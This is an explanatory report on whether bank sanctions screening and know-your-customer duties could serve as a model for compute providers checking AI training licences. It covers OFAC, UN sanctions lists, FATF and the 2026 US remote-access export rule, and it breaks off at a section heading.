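# Bank sanctions screening as a model for compute providers checking AI training licences

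## Why banks are the model for checking AI licences

In sanctions screening, banks compare their customers and payments with official lists of people and firms that the state forbids them to do business with. Several AI governance proposals would give a similar duty to companies that rent out AI chips in large numbers. Before a customer trained a very large model, the company would check that the customer held a licence for it, and would refuse the job if not. No international licence of this kind existed in early December 2026. Banks have screened for decades, with some expensive failures, and several people who design controls on AI training have openly borrowed from their methods.

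### Sanctions and the banks that apply them

Sanctions are restrictions that a government or an international body places on dealings with a country, an organisation or a person. According to the US Treasury, its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers and enforces economic and trade sanctions against countries and groups that may threaten American security, foreign policy or the economy. OFAC also publishes the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list. Some of the people and companies on it belong to a targeted country or act for one, while others, such as terrorists and drug traffickers, are listed without being tied to a targeted country. US persons must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a person or company on the list. OFAC's powers rest on presidential declarations of national emergency, and it applies them to insurers, brokers and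 agents as well as to banks.

Banks nonetheless do much of the work of enforcing sanctions. A bank that finds a forbidden payment must either block it (freeze the money and hold it) or reject it (refuse the payment and leave the money with the sender), depending on the sanctions programme. It must report either action to OFAC within ten business days. Banks outside the United States also have a reason to screen against the American list. Many of them make dollar payments through an account at a correspondent bank, an American bank that pays on their behalf, and OFAC lists losing such accounts among the sanctions a foreign bank can face.

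Comparing names with a sanctions list is of little use to a bank that does not know who its customers are, so banks also have a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish and verify each customer's identity before and during the business relationship. In American law this duty comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, a statute against money laundering, rather than from sanctions law. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a bank identifies its customers and the people who ultimately own them, assesses the risk they pose, examines the riskier ones more closely, continues to monitor customers, and reports suspicious activity to the government.

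It is far easier for a government to instruct banks to block a listed arms dealer's purchases than to warn every shop, landlord and shipping company. Banks are few compared with the people and firms they serve, and almost every sizeable deal passes through one because the buyer has to pay. They keep records of customers and payments for their own purposes, and they can refuse a transaction, which usually stops the deal. Regulation scholars call a private firm in this position a regulatory intermediary. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also cites airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and telecommunications companies, which in some countries must retain data on what their customers do.

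### Compute and the firms that rent it out

Compute is the processing power that AI systems need. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines "training run" broadly enough to include later fine-tuning as well as the first large training. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also uses compute but does not change the model's parameters.

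A FLOP total measures an amount of computation, and the time it takes depends on the number and speed of the chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would need around a week for 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that pace, the same 16 chips would need about two years for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while 10,000 of them at full speed would finish in about 28 hours. Training a large model in a reasonable time therefore requires thousands of chips working together, and most developers cannot afford to build such a system. They rent from a compute provider, a firm such as a cloud company or data-center operator that gives others access to large numbers of AI chips.

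Judged only by the number of firms involved, compute is better suited than money to checks by intermediaries. Heim and colleagues observe that there are far fewer providers able to support the most advanced AI than there are banks. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how outsiders could check developers' claims, attributes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC. Chip ownership is more spread out, though. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. A duty to check licences that applied only to the best-known cloud companies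 would miss many of these chips, and a few thousand are enough for a serious training run.

The claim that everything passes through an intermediary is weaker. Few companies are their own bank, but several leading AI developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centers or belong to the same group as a provider. Heim and colleagues insist that a firm should not escape oversight by labelling its use of chips as internal, and this is surely right as a rule about who is covered. But the employee who should refuse an unlicensed run works for the company that wants it, a practical problem that banks seldom face on this scale.

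Compute providers bill by the hour, so they already know how many chips of each type a customer has used and can estimate total FLOP from that. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* relies on the same billing practice. But a compute bill shows only how much computing was used, whereas a payment order names both the payer and the payee. Egan and Heim concede that heavy use may mean either training or inference, that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and that some providers sell "confidential" services designed to stop the provider from seeing the customer's data.

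The ability to refuse service is probably compute providers' greatest strength as licence checkers. A provider controls the machines and can shut a customer out at any stage, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. By the time a bank discovers a forbidden payment a week late, it has usually already sent the money, but a large training run often lasts weeks or months, so a provider that discovers a missing licence in the second week can still stop it.

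### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies had, by their account, no obligation to verify who was renting advanced AI compute. Chinese firms that could not buy controlled chips could use the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such access because they thought it would reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own supply. They instead proposed KYC checks for customers whose total FLOP exceeded a threshold. They suggested starting at the level used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of projects.

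Above the threshold, a provider would identify the customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), verify the details against government registries, keep records, and report anyone who fitted a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the US Commerce Department. Possible warning signs included being on the SDN list, funding of unclear origin, and a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day had used. The first two come directly from banking. The third resembles the rule that American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, although that sum is fixed, while the warning level for compute would rise as leading models used more.

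Egan and Heim's scheme was mainly for seeing who was training what, and only secondarily for stopping them. They did want the government to bar companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to export restrictions, from using large-scale compute without a licence. They also thought providers could one day confirm that customers complied with safety rules before granting them access. They acknowledged that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute, including some in biochemistry.

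A year later, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, expanded the idea into four roles. The table lists each role with its nearest counterpart in a bank and what Heim and colleagues judged providers could do in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | Nearest counterpart in a bank | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Guarding deposits and customer data | Adequate against opportunists, inadequate against expert, persistent attackers |
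| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their use of compute | Account and payment records | High |
| Verifier | Checks identity, type of job and amount of compute | KYC and questions about odd transactions | Likely for identity and for large jobs; impossible for details of a job without seeing code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Blocking and rejecting | High for a whole account; impossible for a particular model without seeing code or data |

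Licences appear under the last role, enforcement. The paper's examples include restricting access for customers who lack an AI developer licence, and withholding compute for a run above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. The feasibility ratings deserve some caution because they are based on the information and controls that providers have, and no provider had yet tried to enforce a training licence against a customer determined to avoid it.

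American policy moved towards these proposals, then away from them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues based their case study on the order and wanted it extended to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compute thresholds remain in European law. Such thresholds trigger reporting, evaluation and incident monitoring, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, but they do not make developers wait for permission to train.

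Export control has gone further than safety law, most recently with the Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 on data centers that serve Chinese and certain other customers. To comply with export controls, the AI hardware seller Edgevana asks buyers for their legal entity, the intended use and location of the chips, and every owner of 25 percent or more, in a form that should take about 15 minutes (*Export-compliance KYC*). *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on inference, rates access control by providers as deployable now and cites the permission systems that cloud companies already sell. These systems show that a provider can decide which accounts may use which service, but not that it could tell a valid government licence from a forged, expired or borrowed one.

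### Licences that a provider would check

The simplest picture of the licence check is a flow chart in the *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* by AI:FAR, a research programme at the University of Cambridge. If a developer wants to train a large new model but lacks permission to train high-risk models, the compute provider blocks it under know-your-customer (KYC) requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international structure above national rules of this kind. Governments would pre-approve training runs and collect usage reports from data centers, an international agency would certify the governments' systems, and states without certification could not import advanced chips.

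The proposal that borrows most closely from banks is the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Providers would verify the identity of every customer above a threshold, document the project and confirm that it complied with safety rules. They would have to deny large-scale compute to anyone unverified. The paper suggests tying these checks to compute licensing and to existing sanctions lists, such as those of OFAC and the UN Security Council. A provider would then check both that a customer is not on a sanctions list and that it is licensed.

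MIRI's draft treaty relies on the provider much less. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a level that some models had already passed by the end of 2025, and require approval for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would review the training code and data before approving a run in writing. A bank, by contrast, checks names against a list itself and answers for its mistakes afterwards. The treaty would also allow clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s to operate only in declared, monitored sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a governing council, initially the United States and China, that decides unanimously.

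Others would build the licence into the hardware. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes metered training, in which a customer receives permission for a set amount of compute and the chips need new permission once it is used up. The essay's worked example of a global ceiling, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, is a thousand times MIRI's. The closest proposal in American politics is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar outlined in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had rules and a process for reviewing models, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors' summary includes no checking duty for compute providers.

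Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, four require an authority's approval before training, and two include know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers. Only the proposal by Miotti and colleagues has both prior approval and KYC. Few of the eight yet cover what a provider would do when a customer arrives with a licence or without one.

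Licence checks on AI training exist only as proposals, so there is no experience of them to learn from. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) kept that statement in the July 2026 version. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses the conditions for relaxing limits that no international agreement has yet imposed. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal and commercial problems. Banks have dealt with such problems for decades, including customers who hide behind other companies, payments that arrive through another bank, false alarms, and staff under pressure to let business through. Which parts of their screening would work for a provider checking AI training licences?

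## What compute providers must already check

American compute providers are US persons under sanctions law, so they may not rent chips to anyone on the SDN list, whatever the job. Until recently, they had little other legal reason to ask who was using their machines. Export controls now give them one, mostly through rules made in 2026.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls, which may require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS took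 a similar approach to software, allowing foreigners to use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The opinion mattered little while Chinese companies could buy advanced AI chips. In October 2022 BIS began to restrict sales of those chips to China, and renting them became an obvious way around the restriction. An exporter needed a licence to ship a chip to a company in Shenzhen, but the company could rent the same chip in a Malaysian data center without anyone needing a licence.

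### Two false starts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The main requirement, borrowed from American banking, was that each provider run a "customer identification program". Providers would collect and verify each customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment, and the identity of any beneficial owners. They would also report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

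The identity checks were based on a January 2021 presidential order about foreign cyberattacks, and the training reports were based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Biden administration had not issued a final rule when it left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports but did not affect the 2021 order.

The second attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on the weights (the learned parameters) of some AI models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* paired these restrictions with new exceptions and a revised authorisation for data centres that the bureau had vetted.

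One exception covered 18 favoured destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, some buyers who used it had to certify that they would not give anyone outside those destinations the chips or cloud access to them. For shipments above 253,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's speed, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip left.

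A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The TPPs of several chips add up, so 253,000,000 corresponds to about 16,000 H100s.

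No buyer ever had to keep such a promise. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company receives them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the same test covers Macau and every country in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether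 the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS confirmed that it did.

### Naming remote users in advance

The first customer checks for remote compute to take effect were conditions on selling chips to China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences for these sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips, which are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). To qualify, the exporter must certify to BIS that the United States has sufficient supply, that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

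A Chinese buyer may be a cloud company, so the exporter must also ask who will use the chips remotely. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. They must also verify the recipient's KYC checks, its physical security, and its limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights.

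This requirement is stricter than what most banks face, since a bank need not send the government a list of its expected customers. But it applies only to exporters seeking these particular licences, and the chip seller gathers the names, even though it may have no contact with the people renting the chips.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centers outside the United States much more broadly. (Following an executive order, its text uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) BIS controls what happens to the chips and treats serving certain customers as a use that needs a licence, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export.

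The duty falls first on anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to provide a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

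Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Officials may infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a seller does not protect itself by avoiding questions about a data center's customers. Sanctions law is stricter, because a bank can be liable for a forbidden payment that it had no reason to suspect.

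A volume of compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. Newer chips reach this threshold in smaller numbers. About 330 Nvidia B200s are enough, since each has a TPP of about 36,000. The threshold applies to the computing speed available to customers, not the total work they do with it. It is nearly 50 times the 16-H100 limit for undeclared clusters in MIRI's draft treaty.

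Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 15.8 million, to a data center in Japan. If the dealer knows that the operator will rent all of them to the subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, the dealer needs a licence. If the operator has no such customer when the chips arrive but signs one six months later, the operator needs the licence instead. The export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS can regulate a rental contract made long after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that it makes no difference whether the current holder of the chips took part in the original sale.

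An operator cannot stay below the threshold just by splitting its compute between two buildings. If the Shenzhen company's subsidiary rents 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo, each site provides only 6.3 million TPP. But the sites count together, at 12.6 million, if they are "linked data centers", meaning they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for Group D:5 customers separate. This is ordinary legal advice, and it indicates that companies will divide their compute this way.

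BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether anyone in a Group D:5 country or Macau has a stake in a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This enquiry is wider than the licence test. A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder may have neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in China, but the provider still has to discover the shareholder. (A separate rule, which would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, is on hold until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).)

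One exemption depends on how the chips are used rather than who the customer is. No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent several thousand chips for its recommender without a licence but would need one to train a chatbot on them, so the provider would have to know how the company was using the chips.

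Data centers that already served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that keep serving these customers without one "face future export restrictions". BIS has limited direct power over foreign operators, but they will probably want more American chips, so they have reason to take the threat seriously. Foreign banks are in a closely similar position because they fear losing their correspondent accounts at American banks. BIS has also warned of possible import restrictions and tighter chip controls for governments that tolerate evasion.

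Location alone triggers a second part of the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### What lawyers dispute

The most awkward question is whether earlier data center projects with remote Chinese users were legal. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of those projects as significant but contestable. Wiley Rein's reading favours the operators, since it holds that American export controls did not bar such access before November 2026. This matters to an operator deciding whether to apply within the 90 days, because an application discloses the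 existing service to BIS.

The threshold and the method of adding up access are also unsettled, and Morrison Foerster identifies both as issues on which companies should comment. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The difference would matter greatly to a provider with ten unrelated Chinese customers each renting 100 H100s, because they could be counted separately or as 1,000 chips.

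Companies could not raise these points beforehand because BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the 90 days run out, so operators may have to apply under terms that BIS later changes.

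The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS said in its press release of 15 November 2026 that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." OFAC is part of the Treasury, but nothing in the press release indicates that OFAC's staff took part.

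### A licence for chips, not for training

Unlike the proposed AI training licence, the remote-access licence permits someone to supply chips for certain customers to use, and apart from the recommender exemption it does not depend on what those customers do with them. A Chinese drug company that rents 800 H100s in Japan to analyse medical images triggers the requirement, but the rule would not apply to a British start-up that rented 50,000 in the same data center and trained a model without testing it. BIS may consider the intended use when it decides an application, but its stated concern is military and intelligence advantage, and the rule sets no safety standard for models.

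The November rule also differs from the training proposals in who holds the licence. Under the proposals, a developer would obtain the licence and the provider would check it. Under the rule, the exporter or the data center applies, so the customer has no licence to show. Providers will gain experience in tracing a customer's ultimate parent and adding up the chips the customer uses, both of which a training licence would require, but not in checking whether a customer's licence is genuine and covers the run in question.

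Chips inside the United States are another gap. BIS wrote the new control for overseas data centers, and Wiley Rein concludes that it narrows the 2009 position without overturning it. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Virginia therefore still seems to fall outside the licence requirement. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of chips directly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, but BIS based the November rule on the existing 2018 act instead.

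### Duties in other countries

Elsewhere, the nearest equivalents come from other branches of law, and the European Union's sanctions against Russia are the closest to a bank's duty. The October 2025 package bans high-performance computing services for the Russian government and for companies established in Russia, so a European provider has to screen for these customers. It doesn't have to count the chips they use, because the ban covers any amount.

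China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. British sanctions law forbids companies, including cloud providers, from making economic resources available to people on the British sanctions list. Neither law sets a threshold for computing power. For Singapore's data centers, the American rule is probably more pressing, since exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries.

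## How UN sanctions lists reach private banks

A licence check in one country would achieve little if a developer could rent the same chips in another, so compute providers in many countries would have to act on the same licences. The United Nations has long dealt with a similar problem with banks. Its Security Council keeps lists of people and organisations whose assets every member state must freeze. The UN cannot give orders to banks, so each government has to pass the lists on to the banks in its country.

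### One name's path to the bank

The 1267 list takes its name from resolution 1267, which the UN Security Council adopted in 1999 against the Taliban. Later resolutions extended the sanctions to al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State) and moved the Taliban to a separate list. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to impose measures that bind every member state.

A committee of the Council's 15 members runs the list. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1267/1989/2253 Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant*, the committee adds names, decides on exemptions, considers requests for removal and reviews old entries. Under rules from the UN Security Council (2023), it normally meets in closed session. It decides by consensus, so a single member can delay a listing.

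Masood Azhar, founder of the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, stayed off the list for a decade this way. India first asked for his listing in 2009, and China held up the request several times before dropping its objection. Once the committee listed him on 1 May 2019, Pakistan ordered a freeze of his assets within two days.

Once the committee has listed someone, a national regulator usually tells financial firms. In March 2022, for instance, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) circulated a change to the 1267 list that gave a man's nationality, passport number and aliases, including one marked "low quality". Banks load such details into their screening software and must freeze the account if they find a match.

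UN notices of sanctions list changes can be slow. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces a UN email about a change to the North Korea list. The committee made the change on Friday 13 November 2026, and the email went out on Monday afternoon. The change only amended an existing entry, but the same delay after a new listing would give the account holder enough time to empty an account.

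### Three ways to give a UN listing legal force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against financial crime and assesses how well countries meet them. Its Recommendation 6 covers terrorism. As published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean partner body, *Recommendation 6* requires countries to freeze a listed person's assets "without delay" and ensure that nobody makes funds available to that person, directly or indirectly. Recommendation 7 sets the same standard for UN sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. FATF defines "without delay" as, ideally, within hours of the UN's decision.

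Britain meets this standard most easily because its regulations apply to anyone on the UN list, so a new listing takes legal effect at once without a minister having to sign anything. Pakistan gives listings legal force through government orders under a 1948 act. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) said that a new order would clarify the freezing procedure for provincial authorities, which suggests that some of them had been unsure what to do.

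The United States makes its own listings. American banks have to freeze assets when OFAC adds a name to the SDN list, and a UN decision alone does not oblige them to do so. OFAC may add the name long before the UN acts, afterwards or never. It listed Azhar in November 2010, eight and a half years before the UN did.

In the European Union, the Commission adds the name by adopting a regulation, which binds banks in every member state. FATF's evaluations of EU members in the 2010s recorded gaps of several days to several weeks between the UN's decision and the EU's. Several members have since adopted national rules to cover the gap. From July 2027, an EU regulation will also require banks to record what a newly UN-listed customer holds and moves during the gap.

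The slower routes give the listed person a better chance of a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the 1267 list, because the EU had given him neither reasons nor a chance to respond. The UN listing still stood, so EU governments had conflicting duties under the UN Charter and EU law. Giving UN listings automatic legal effect avoids the delay, but a court may eventually object to it.

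### How well states comply

FATF rates a country's laws separately from their results. Assessors first grade the country's compliance with each recommendation from "non-compliant" to "compliant", mostly by reading statutes. They then grade effectiveness from "low" to "high", checking, for example, whether banks found and froze listed people's assets.

Countries evidently find it easier to pass the laws than to apply them effectively. In April 2022 FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012. In June 2025 it reported that only 16 percent of the countries assessed had reached high or substantial effectiveness in applying UN financial sanctions against weapons proliferation. The first figure covers all 40 recommendations and the second covers only one area, so the two can't be compared exactly.

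FATF cannot fine a country. It puts pressure on countries mainly through two public lists: a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of those it considers high-risk, which has long included North Korea and Iran. Rietbroek, writing for a professional association of sanctions specialists, explains that FATF has treated six recommendations as essential, including Recommendation 6 but not Recommendation 7. Poor ratings on three of the six could lead to a closer review and then to the grey list.

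Foreign banks then become wary of customers from the listed country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and drew up its new freezing order and guidelines during that period. The listing probably contributed to these changes, though the timing does not prove it.

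FATF also changes its standards as problems appear. It has revised its Recommendations (2012) many times, including a 2017 change to the definition of "without delay", and last amended them in June 2026. According to New Kerala's *FATF Updates Anti-Terror Sanctions to Protect Humanitarian Aid Flow* (2026), the June 2026 amendment requires countries to apply the UN's humanitarian exemptions so that freezes do not block aid.

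### North Korea without the UN's experts

FATF reviews a country's whole system, and only every few years. To investigate particular violations, the Security Council relied on panels of independent experts, who named the companies, ships and banks involved. The North Korea panel needed the Council to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April.

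The sanctions remained in force, and the committee and its list still existed, so the committee could still amend an entry in November 2026. But the Council no longer had an independent source of evidence that all its members had, at least formally, accepted.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), draws on open sources and information from the participating governments. Before publishing it, the team notified 35 countries and invited them to respond. The longest country chapter covers Russia, followed by China. Neither country belongs to the team, so both can dismiss the findings as the work of their rivals.

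It is less clear whether enforcement has suffered. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reported allegations by a Seoul-based rights group and the British research group Data Desk that North Korea's banned coal exports have rebounded without UN oversight. But the UN panel had reported illegal coal shipments year after year, so its presence had not stopped the trade. Its replacement has at least kept attention on the sanctions. Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that eleven countries and the EU reaffirmed their monitoring in late October 2026 and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions.

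### Iran and a disputed list

Governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended them but included a "snapback" procedure to restore them. Once a party to the deal reported serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, so Russia and China could not use theirs to block the return. France, Germany and Britain began the procedure in August 2025. The UN recorded four votes for a draft resolution to extend the relief and nine against, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

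Britain's delegate told the UN Security Council that six resolutions were back in force. Russia's delegate said that those six had lapsed in 2015 and that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired on 18 October 2025, leaving nothing to enforce. China takes much the same view.

The dispute then spread to the other sanctions committees, because members normally agree on all the committee chairs as a package, and Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee. By July 2026 the Council had gone longer without appointing chairs than at any time since it began recording these decisions in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council's monthly presidents handled urgent work in the chairs' place, including requests for exemptions and new listings. China did this for the North Korea committee in May but declined to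 circulate the Iran committee's report, which Colombia then circulated in June.

The Iran expert panel never started work. The Secretary-General proposed experts, but the Council's members never approved them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The mandate ran out nine days later. By 1 October, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the United States was seeking a substitute, much as governments had done for North Korea.

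A bank in Frankfurt must now freeze the assets of Iranians on the restored UN list, because the EU put the sanctions back into its own law within days. A bank in Shanghai has no such order from its government. It may still turn the same people away if they are on the US SDN list and it fears losing its correspondent account in New York, but it would then be responding to American power rather than to the UN list.

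### The same chain for AI licences

An international licence system could copy this chain. An international body would keep a register of licensed training runs, each state would require its compute providers to consult the register, and a national regulator would check that they did.

Britain's method seems the best model for national law. If national statutes referred to the register as it stood on the day of the check, a new licence would take effect everywhere at once. Under the American method, each government would have to approve the licence again, so a developer using chips in three countries would need three further approvals. States would probably still want some power of review, and after the Kadi case they should expect court challenges from developers who lose a licence.

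The regulator would need to know which companies to supervise, which is harder for compute than for banking because data centers, unlike banks, usually do not need a licence to operate. Providers would need a register that their systems could query at any hour and a rule for what to do when the register is offline.

A state's refusal to take part could do more damage to a licensing system than to sanctions. A sanctioned person who banks in a non-cooperating country will often still want to pay someone abroad, and the payment may then reach a bank that does screen. A training run, however, can take place entirely inside one country, and the developer can then send the finished model anywhere as a file. Developers could avoid the licence checks if even one non-participating state had enough chips, so the strongest pressure would have to come earlier, through the supply of chips. Belfield's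 proposal to bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips would apply that pressure.

Peer assessment could show which participating states had passed the rule without enforcing it. Assessors could, for example, ask providers to run a test job under a withdrawn licence and see how many refused. They would have to work faster than FATF, whose current round of evaluations takes about six years. This should be possible because far fewer countries have large AI data centers than have banks.

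A public list of deficient countries would probably influence states that want foreign chips and investment. The United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data centers, spent two years on FATF's grey list and carried out reforms to get off it. A list would have less effect on the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. FATF gave the United States its lowest effectiveness grade for company ownership in 2016 but did not grey-list it, and it has never grey-listed China.

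Both UN disputes also suggest how an AI agreement could set up its monitoring. The North Korea panel closed because its mandate needed regular renewal by the Council, and Russia vetoed the renewal. If the panel had been permanent unless the Council voted to abolish it, a veto could have kept it open. An AI agreement could establish its inspectors on those terms. It could also name a court or arbitrator to decide whether the agreement was still in force, so that providers did not get opposite answers from two governments.

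### Who has to act quickly

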